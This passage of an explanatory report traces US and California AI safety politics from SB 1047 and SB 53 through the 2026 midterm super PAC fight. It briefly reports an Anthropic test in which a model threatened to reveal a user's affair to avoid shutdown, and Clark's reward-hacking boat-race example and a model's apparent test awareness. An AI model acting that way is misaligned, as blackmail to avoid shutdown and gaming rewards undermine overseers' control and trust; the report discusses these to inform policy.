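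None of this changed Andreessen Horowitz's position. Tong reported for Reuters that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, still hoped for a veto just before the final vote. The firm held its position partly because no amendment could have satisfied the objections in its letter and still left a frontier-safety bill. It argued that the law should punish harmful conduct rather than regulate development, that federal crimes already covered the worst harms, and that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce.

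Y Combinator also opposed the bill and warned that it could send developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this "categorically false" and a scare tactic, according to Transformer. The warning had a little basis in the bill's perjury clause, under which an executive who knowingly lied in a certification could have faced prosecution. But the bill never made it a crime to fail to foresee misuse, and the perjury clause was removed before the bill reached Newsom.

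Trade associations opposed the bill more bluntly. After the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. The technology group Chamber of Progress said legislators were acting on science-fiction fantasies, and joined the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and NetChoice in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill (Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*).

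### Musk and the lab employees

Elon Musk was the most prominent industry figure to endorse SB 1047. On August 26, 2024, he posted that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that the bill would probably affect Musk's own company, xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and this may have made the bill more appealing to him, but it would have bound xAI on the same terms as OpenAI.

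On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to support the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI had opposed the bill, Google had opposed it unless amended, and Meta had attacked it. The letter is good evidence that not everyone who built these companies' models shared the companies' positions. It can't show how common the dissent was, because the signers were a small fraction of the five companies' staff and some had already left.

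### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

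Newsom's objections differed from the industry's main arguments, although he shared its concern about curtailing innovation. Investors had complained that the thresholds would cover too many developers, while Newsom complained that they covered too few models. He also explicitly rejected the central argument of OpenAI's letter, that California should not regulate risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

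After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published a report in June 2025 with recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener rewrote his bill based on the report.

### What SB 53 dropped and kept

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's subject and its computing threshold, and removes most of what told developers how to behave.

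| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models over 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses the content, then must publish and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty |
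| Release | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No prohibition |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit from 2026 | Developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
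| Computing providers | Must identify large customers | No duty |

SB 53 became even less strict as it moved through the Legislature. In July 2025 an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million. By September the bill's authors had raised the threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the planned audits. The committee's September 11 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says they made these changes to address opponents' concerns.

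Two less noticed cuts matter for safety. The July version would have made developers report any theft of a model's weights, but the final law counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and quietly kept it, the developer might not have to report the theft. The July version would also have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. Under the final law, they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

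The duties that survived still have some force. Whistleblowers can report to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Developers that train a frontier model must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, even if their revenue is below $500 million.

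### Who stood where on SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the last major amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic said it still preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing without a consensus in Washington. It welcomed disclosure requirements in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047.

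In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The letter proposed a substitute for SB 53's requirements rather than changes to particular clauses. A company that had signed the EU code, as OpenAI had, would have had no separate duties to California, though the code also requires safety plans. People often describe the letter as opposition to SB 53, and OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofits that had backed the bill. The final law grants a small part of OpenAI's request by letting the state accept an equally strict federal rule for incident reporting.

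Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code, responded more mildly to SB 53 than to SB 1047. After the Legislature passed SB 53, the company said the bill had room for improvement but called it a step in the right direction. Andreessen Horowitz credited the bill with making allowances for start-ups but objected that it regulated the development of AI.

Among trade associations, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The Assembly committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments.

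| Actor | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended; later, benefits likely outweigh costs | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept federal or EU compliance instead |
| Meta | Registered "concerns" | Called it a step in the right direction, after passage |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Not named in the committee's summary |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Endorsed | Not named in the committee's summary |
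| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Objected to regulating development |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | Not named in the committee's summary |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Asked for changes to protect open source | Not named in the committee's summary |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed, and called the bill beyond repair | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
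| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Asked for a veto | Opposed |

### Changed text or changed circumstances

The political context changed along with the bill between 2024 and 2025. Trump revoked the Biden executive order that OpenAI had relied on, the Senate struck the moratorium, and the EU published its code of practice. The second bill also gained credibility by drawing on the work of Newsom's working group. Any of these changes might have shifted a company's position, regardless of the bill's text.

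The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 are a cleaner test of whether the bill's text affected companies' and trade groups' positions, because little else changed in those weeks. Anthropic had withheld support but cautiously favored the amended bill. Andreessen Horowitz did not change its position, although the amendments addressed many of its specific complaints, and the California Chamber said the amended bill could not be fixed. So the text mattered to Anthropic, while the other two had objections that these amendments did not address.

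The same division reappeared in 2025 over SB 53. Meta had complained about tests without standards and about duties on open-source developers. SB 53 imposes neither a prescribed test nor a shutdown duty, and Meta softened its position. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to regulating development, which SB 53 still does, and it kept objecting even though the bill had a revenue threshold of the kind its own staff had recommended to protect start-ups. OpenAI had objected to state regulation of frontier models, and it continued to look for a way around a separate California regime. A general change in circumstances would not obviously explain why each company's response matched its objection from a year earlier. Meta's case is the weakest evidence of the three, because the company risked very little by praising a bill that had already passed.

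Circumstances explain more of the change in OpenAI's argument. The company preferred a single set of rules throughout. In 2024 it could point to the executive order as the beginning of a federal regime. By August 2025 that order had been revoked, and OpenAI instead cited the EU code, which it had signed.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in good part because of its provisions. The bill set the 15-day deadline Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, left contractors out of the whistleblower rules, dropped the duties on computing providers and let developers write their own plans. Anthropic's doubts about Congress were not new, since it had expressed them in its August 2024 letter. But Anthropic settled for less than it had said was needed. SB 53 lacks the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In the August letter, Anthropic had also warned that transparency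 alone would let companies publish very weak plans, and had listed "harder incentives" among the essentials of a good law. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and a published plan could help a court decide what a careful developer would have done.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 only partly explain why he signed SB 53. His veto message objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections also apply to SB 53, and its revenue threshold narrows the main duties further. SB 53 better fits his demand for an evidence-based approach, because the working group had reported by then and the bill requires the state's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year. The lighter burden on developers probably also influenced his decision.

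The California Chamber's position is harder to classify. It called SB 1047 irreparable but opposed SB 53 only unless amended. It had taken this softer position by July 2025, before amendments removed the audits and cut the penalty. The switch from safety mandates to disclosure may have softened its opposition. It may also have expected Newsom to sign a bill based on his own working group's report, which would have made negotiating over the text more useful than campaigning for a veto again.

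## Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration

In May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Anthropic publicly opposed the proposal, and in October David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win regulation that suited it. The later disputes concerned Anthropic's models rather than safety bills. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw two of them.

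### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so the moratorium could pass without the 60 votes that an ordinary preemption bill would need. The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, tied its version to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The moratorium covered much more than frontier safety. It would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures, by the count in Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*.

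Dario Amodei argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in a June 2025 New York Times article, which The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes at length. He accepted that a patchwork of state laws might burden companies and weaken the country against China. But he called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" because he expected AI to change the world fundamentally within perhaps two years. He also objected that Congress was offering no federal rule to replace the state laws. He proposed a national transparency standard that would require developers to publish how they test models and what they do to reduce the risks. To show why the public needed this information, he described an Anthropic test in which the company's newest model threatened to expose a user's affair if he shut it down.

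Amodei was willing to let such a federal standard override state laws. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted one national rule. At a Senate hearing in May, he told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation," as PBS reported. But Amodei wanted to keep the state laws until a federal one existed, while Altman was willing to block them before then.

Most of the large companies that took a position sided with Altman. *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) listed Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, among the moratorium's supporters. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had pressed the Senate to pass it, according to unnamed sources in a Financial Times report summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. INCOMPAS, a trade association to which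 all four companies belong, lobbied for it openly.

Another trade association, TechNet, had earlier suggested a narrower version to the federal government, covering only state laws on developing frontier models and only until national standards existed. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* notes that TechNet's members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic's own submission did not mention preemption. TechNet's letters are poor evidence of what Anthropic wanted, since the two later took different positions on SB 53.

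The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, a margin that exaggerates the opposition. Days earlier, Cruz had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut the period to five years and exempt some state laws. Blackburn had worried about the moratorium's effect on laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. The deal collapsed, and she joined Democrats in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, so Cruz voted to remove his own proposal.

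Anthropic's opposition probably made little difference to the result. A majority of Republican governors had written to Congress against the moratorium, and the senator who broke the deal cared mainly about child safety and privacy. But Amodei had publicly opposed a measure the administration wanted and continued to pursue. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws.

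### Clark's essay and the charge of regulatory capture

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He argued that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and so do not fully understand what they have made. As an example, he cited Sonnet 4.5, a new Anthropic model that sometimes acted in tests as though it was aware of being a tool. He also noted that AI tools had begun to write useful parts of the code for training their successors.

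Clark illustrated the danger with an experiment that he and Amodei had described at OpenAI in 2016. Researchers trained a program to get a high score in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the program learned to circle in the middle of the course, crashing and catching fire each time, because this earned more points. Clark thinks language models have the same problem, because training rewards something that only roughly matches what developers want. When he speaks of optimism, he means that he expects AI to become far more capable, but he is also "deeply afraid."

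His policy advice was mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public, and the public to force them to publish data on jobs, child safety and misaligned systems. He did not mention SB 53. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers cover for more ambitious measures, and that a transparency regime should be in place before one comes, which a suspicious reader could take as a sign of larger aims.

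Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means shaping rules for one's own benefit. Sacks was applying Andreessen's 2023 bootlegger argument to a specific company. Sacks was himself a venture capitalist whose firm had invested early in Uber, SpaceX and Palantir, according to PYMNTS's *Tensions Flare Between White House and Anthropic Over AI Regulation* (2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported.

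The people who then took sides had interests in the dispute. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and large Democratic donor whose venture firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys." In response, Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, replied "Indeed." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using one state to write AI law for the whole country. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) presented the exchange as a widening rift in Silicon Valley.

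The exchange is a poor guide to who supported safety bills, because party loyalty and rivalry between companies explain the sides people took better than the contents of any bill. Hoffman also praised OpenAI, Google and Microsoft for deploying AI responsibly, but none of them had endorsed SB 53. Musk agreed with a man who blamed Anthropic for state regulation, though he himself had endorsed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier.

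Amodei answered on October 21 without naming Sacks. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) listed Anthropic's work with the government, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had disagreed with only one provision of the budget bill, the moratorium, and repeated its reasons for backing SB 53. He responded to the argument that state laws would help China by saying that selling China advanced American chips was the greater danger. He also rejected a claim that Anthropic's models were unusually biased, because Sacks had accused the company of bringing in "woke AI" through Democratic states.

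### How well the charge fits SB 53

SB 53 is the obvious test of the charge, because Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse it. The law requires little or nothing of start-ups, because its main duties apply only to the largest developers, those with revenue above $500 million.

Anthropic was earning at a rate of $7 billion a year by October 2025, so it was subject to the full set of duties. It also supported the exemption for smaller companies, which a company trying to burden start-ups would have opposed. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption.

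SB 53 could help Anthropic against other large labs. Anthropic already published much of what the law requires, so it would have less work to do to comply than a rival that had disclosed less. This advantage is small, since Google and OpenAI can easily write a safety plan. It is also not evidence of bad faith, because a company that sincerely believed in disclosure would practice it early and then ask for a law requiring it of everyone.

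Sacks's second claim, about the "frenzy," is weaker. State legislators were already considering more than 1,000 AI bills when the Senate voted in July 2025, two months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Many of these bills concerned issues such as deepfakes, hiring or privacy, on which Anthropic was not the main campaigner. Anthropic had also not fully endorsed SB 1047 in 2024.

The charge is more plausible as a prediction about what Anthropic would ask for next. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks repeated it in August 2026 against Amodei's proposals for government control over access to the most powerful models. Sacks argued that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors. A power to block releases could eliminate such competitors, especially developers of open-weight models, while a duty to publish a plan could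 not. The effect would depend on which models the law covers and who runs the tests.

Commentators disagreed about Anthropic's motives. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate publicity that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. He also cited Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried but thought the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway. 404 Media, in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, considered Clark's warnings self-serving, but thought Sacks and Musk were poorly placed to accuse him because they had influenced AI policy by working for the president.

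### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic had already annoyed the administration in 2025 by barring the use of its Claude models in law-enforcement work. In February 2026, a similar disagreement with the Pentagon, over limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, ended the relationship that Amodei had cited four months earlier.

On February 27 Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic and allowed six months to wind down the work. He accused the company of endangering troops and national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defense contracts. This threatened Anthropic's business with both the Pentagon and military contractors. Amodei told CBS News that the company was patriotic but would not give up its "red lines," according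 to Ma (2026) in Fortune.

Anthropic had not refused military work in general. The US military used a Palantir targeting system that included Claude during operations in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in Goldman's *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026).

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. In a staff memo that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments lies. Unhappy OpenAI employees asked on the company's internal messaging system whether their executives had given in to the government, and at least one left for Anthropic, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI's Altman, Anthropic's Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. Altman later said that OpenAI had been trying to calm the situation and "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement.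 Anthropic gained customers in the meantime, as Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store in 16 countries.

The Pentagon dispute was about what a customer could do with a product it was buying, not about safety legislation such as SB 53, which regulates how developers manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic could consistently ask for laws binding every large developer and refuse terms that one government department wanted in a contract. But the dispute did affect the argument over legislation, because it made OpenAI and Anthropic more hostile to each other just as their allies were starting to spend on opposite sides of the midterm elections. Anthropic had given $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action two weeks earlier.

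The dispute also complicates the charge of regulatory capture. The government has just banned Anthropic from federal work, so the company has plainly not captured the federal government. It might still have been trying to, or it might have hoped for more success in the states.

### The order to withdraw two models

*AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that as late as February 2026 the administration let companies release models without any government vetting. This changed after Anthropic and OpenAI developed powerful new models, partly because officials feared their use in cyberattacks. In May the White House drafted an executive order to set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. Lawfare reported that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony, then called it off about three hours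 beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called Trump to object, according to press accounts summarized by Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) confirmed that all three spoke with Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Trump said he did not want to hinder the country's lead over China. The objection is striking because the process was voluntary, so it would have burdened companies much less than the bills they usually opposed.

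The delay lasted less than two weeks. On June 2 the White House released an order that closely resembled the draft, as Hendrix noted in *A Big AI Week in Washington* (2026). Ten days later, before anyone had put the voluntary process into practice, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send or sell abroad, but a model that anyone can use online also has foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other labs.

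Within weeks the restrictions spread to OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners at the administration's request. In late June the administration eased the controls on Anthropic's Mythos model but kept its Fable model blocked without explanation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Both models were available again on July 1. By July 10 OpenAI and Anthropic had each obtained government approval before releasing their latest models widely, after negotiating with several agencies that sometimes disagreed, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

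The administration used trade powers it already had, without any new law from Congress. As with the Pentagon's ban, the dispute was not over a safety bill. The effect on the companies was still heavier than anything in SB 53, which leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. The Commerce Department took that decision away by letter and published no test that a model had to pass.

The order also put Anthropic and OpenAI in the same position for the first time since the moratorium fight, because both had an interest in knowing what the government would require before they spent months preparing a release. Anthropic later included limits on executive power over models in its proposals for federal law. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had finished its voluntary framework by August, but that the framework covered only cybersecurity risk and Senate Democrats still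 called the administration's approach "ad hoc."

### Whether deregulation's backers changed their minds

Some of the industry's best-known figures had donated to support Trump. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $500,000 each to his super PAC, MAGA Inc., in February 2025 and another $5 million in March, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million that September, according to The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*. In December, the administration formally withdrew a Biden-era proposal that would have required AI companies to report on their tests. The donations probably didn't cause the withdrawal, since Trump had revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025, before any of them were made.

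In late June 2026, Politico reported that parts of the industry now looked back fondly on Biden's approach. Other outlets presented the story as a change of heart by the people who had funded deregulation. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) wrote that executives at frontier AI companies, whom she did not name, had told Politico that the administration's improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed.

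PYMNTS attributed the harshest comparison to Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology and is not an executive. Khan said the new system was far more damaging than Biden's policies, including the export controls. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks and therefore failing to prepare or hire experts, and he said they had stopped almost all new releases. The claim about releases looks exaggerated, given how soon OpenAI and Anthropic got their approvals. His point about preparation is stronger, since the government had no working procedure when it decided that some models were dangerous.

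The other person PYMNTS named was Paul Lekas, head of policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade association that represents some leading AI companies. Lekas wanted "a formal process" in place of one-off licenses. An unnamed adviser to major labs said companies were "walking on eggshells" because they feared that complaining would bring more export controls. This could explain why no executive spoke on the record, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether the unnamed executives had ever supported deregulation, and some may not have. Amodei, whose company suffered most from the controls, had backed Kamala Harris against Trump in 2024.

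A request for a formal process is also largely consistent with what OpenAI and TechNet sought in 2025, when they asked for national rules as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws. Written federal rules became more attractive in June 2026, when companies instead faced a letter from the Commerce Secretary, but their opinion of safety regulation might not have changed.

The named opponents of regulation mostly kept their positions. Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture in August. In late September Trump, who had rejected calls to slow AI development, signed a 308-word voluntary pact under which labs would monitor their own safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), panelists at events Andreessen Horowitz organized in San Francisco the following week praised the government's support for the industry, and founders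 and investors there expected its hands-off approach to raise profits in defense and security. They had less reason than the frontier labs to reconsider, because the June controls applied to the makers of the most powerful models and not to the start-ups that build products with them.

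## Rival political committees in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, a month after the Senate struck the moratorium from Trump's budget bill, Marc Andreessen and others who wanted Congress to override state AI laws launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Supporters of stricter regulation responded a few months later with a nonprofit, Public First Action, and several affiliated super PACs. Each network had spent more than $50 million on the midterms by November 2026, according to its own figures or press counts. Most of the traceable money came from a handful of people and one company, Anthropic.

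### Leading the Future

The first donors to Leading the Future included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI search company Perplexity. The investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, were also early donors, according to Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026). A spokesman said the group supports politicians "who want a smart national regulatory framework for AI," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). In practice, that framework means light federal rules that override state laws.

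Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains that Fairshake raised a very large fund, punished candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Fairshake's advertisements mostly avoided mentioning cryptocurrency, and Leading the Future planned to avoid mentioning AI in the same way. It passes most of its money to two affiliates, Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targets Republicans. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and an American Mission one calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Neither mentioned AI. Public First's committees ran similar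 advertisements in Texas.

Reports of what Leading the Future raised differ by about $50 million, probably because some of them count pledges. The group announced $125 million in commitments to itself and associated organizations at the start of 2026, when together they held over $70 million in cash. By June 22 it had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million, according to KERA News (2026). Koltai and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that it had received $125 million, but this is hard to reconcile with the group's other figures. The super PAC had paid out about $52 million by early November, including $20 million to each affiliate. If it had received $125 million, it would have had more than $70 million left, but The Intercept's analysis put the whole network's cash at $34 million in October, according to Bot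 Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the group, $20 million in February, it said the group wants transparency rules for frontier developers, tighter export controls on AI chips, and regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group also wants a federal framework, but opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic added that such rules would bring the company more scrutiny and should not apply to small developers, which answers Sacks's charge of regulatory capture from four months earlier.

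The nonprofit funds Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Koltai's figures show that it had given the three committees about $24 million by early November. They supported Republicans including Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*.

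Public First Action reported on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Outsiders can't confirm the total. Scripps News wrote that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but Anthropic had given only $20 million by then and announced a second $20 million gift in July. If the second gift came on top of the $80 million, Anthropic's share of the new total was at most two-fifths.

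Most of the publicly identifiable donors gave directly to the super PACs. Besides Dario Amodei, they include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that raising money through a nonprofit of this kind "seems pretty standard." The practice is legal, but donor anonymity is somewhat at odds with a campaign to make AI companies more transparent.

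Both networks also spent money in ways voters would have struggled to follow. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The fund then spent $2 million helping Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator who had championed AI regulation, in his congressional primary. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that neither group disclosed the transfer before the vote. Bot Mutiny reported that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

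| | Leading the Future | Public First Action and its super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state laws | Congress should override them with one national framework | Congress may override them only with stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Pledges or targets | $125 million in commitments, start of 2026 | Target of $50 million, February 2026 |
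| Money raised | More than $75 million by June 22, 2026 | More than $80 million by June 30, 2026, by its own count |
| Money spent | At least $54 million, counted after the election | More than $63 million, by its own count after the election |

The spending totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and are larger than the sums that federal filings link to particular candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that puts spending by AI super PACs on all sides at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The difference probably includes running costs, state races, grants to other groups and issue advertisements.

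### Meta and the companies outside both networks

Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates from either party who favor AI development. State legislators were writing most of the AI laws. The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project. Both figures are announced plans, so they are not comparable with what the other two networks spent. But the money clearly came from the company, which made Meta's position easier to identify than that of a company whose executives donate privately.

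Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet kept to ordinary corporate PACs, which give limited sums to candidates of both parties. Nvidia had no PAC. All four companies lobby on AI, but they stayed out of the fight over Congress, which therefore involved fewer companies than headlines about "AI money" suggest. Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits. That total includes money from donors who were trying to defeat each other's candidates.

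The main donors to Leading the Future had a financial interest in OpenAI, as its president or as investors, and the main known donor to Public First Action was Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Commercial rivalry could therefore account for some of the hostility between the two committees. It explains their policies poorly, because the transparency rules that Public First Action wants would bind Anthropic as well as OpenAI. It also doesn't explain why some OpenAI employees gave to the side that favors regulation, or why the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded a separate super PAC, You Can Push Back. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes that super PAC as focused mainly on AI regulation.

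Both networks say they want federal rules. They disagree mostly about what should happen to state laws until Congress writes strong federal ones, as Altman and Amodei did in 2025. A donor who dislikes a patchwork of state laws could give to Leading the Future without opposing safety regulation in general, so a donation is better evidence of the donor's views on preemption than of their views on any particular safety duty.

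### OpenAI's decision not to give

On February 12, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its first gift, Chris Lehane told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would not fund super PACs or social-welfare nonprofits, though employees could support whomever they liked. Lehane told CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending and that AI policy should transcend partisan politics, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. Neither reason is an objection to Leading the Future's goals.

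Gold presented the memo alongside the donations of Brockman and several of OpenAI's largest investors. Semafor did not distinguish the company's money from theirs that day, describing Leading the Future as "Open AI-backed" and OpenAI as a top political spender. That description was wrong about the company's own spending. But Brockman was OpenAI's president, Lehane had advised on creating the super PAC, and the group's main demand, one national framework in place of state laws, was also OpenAI's.

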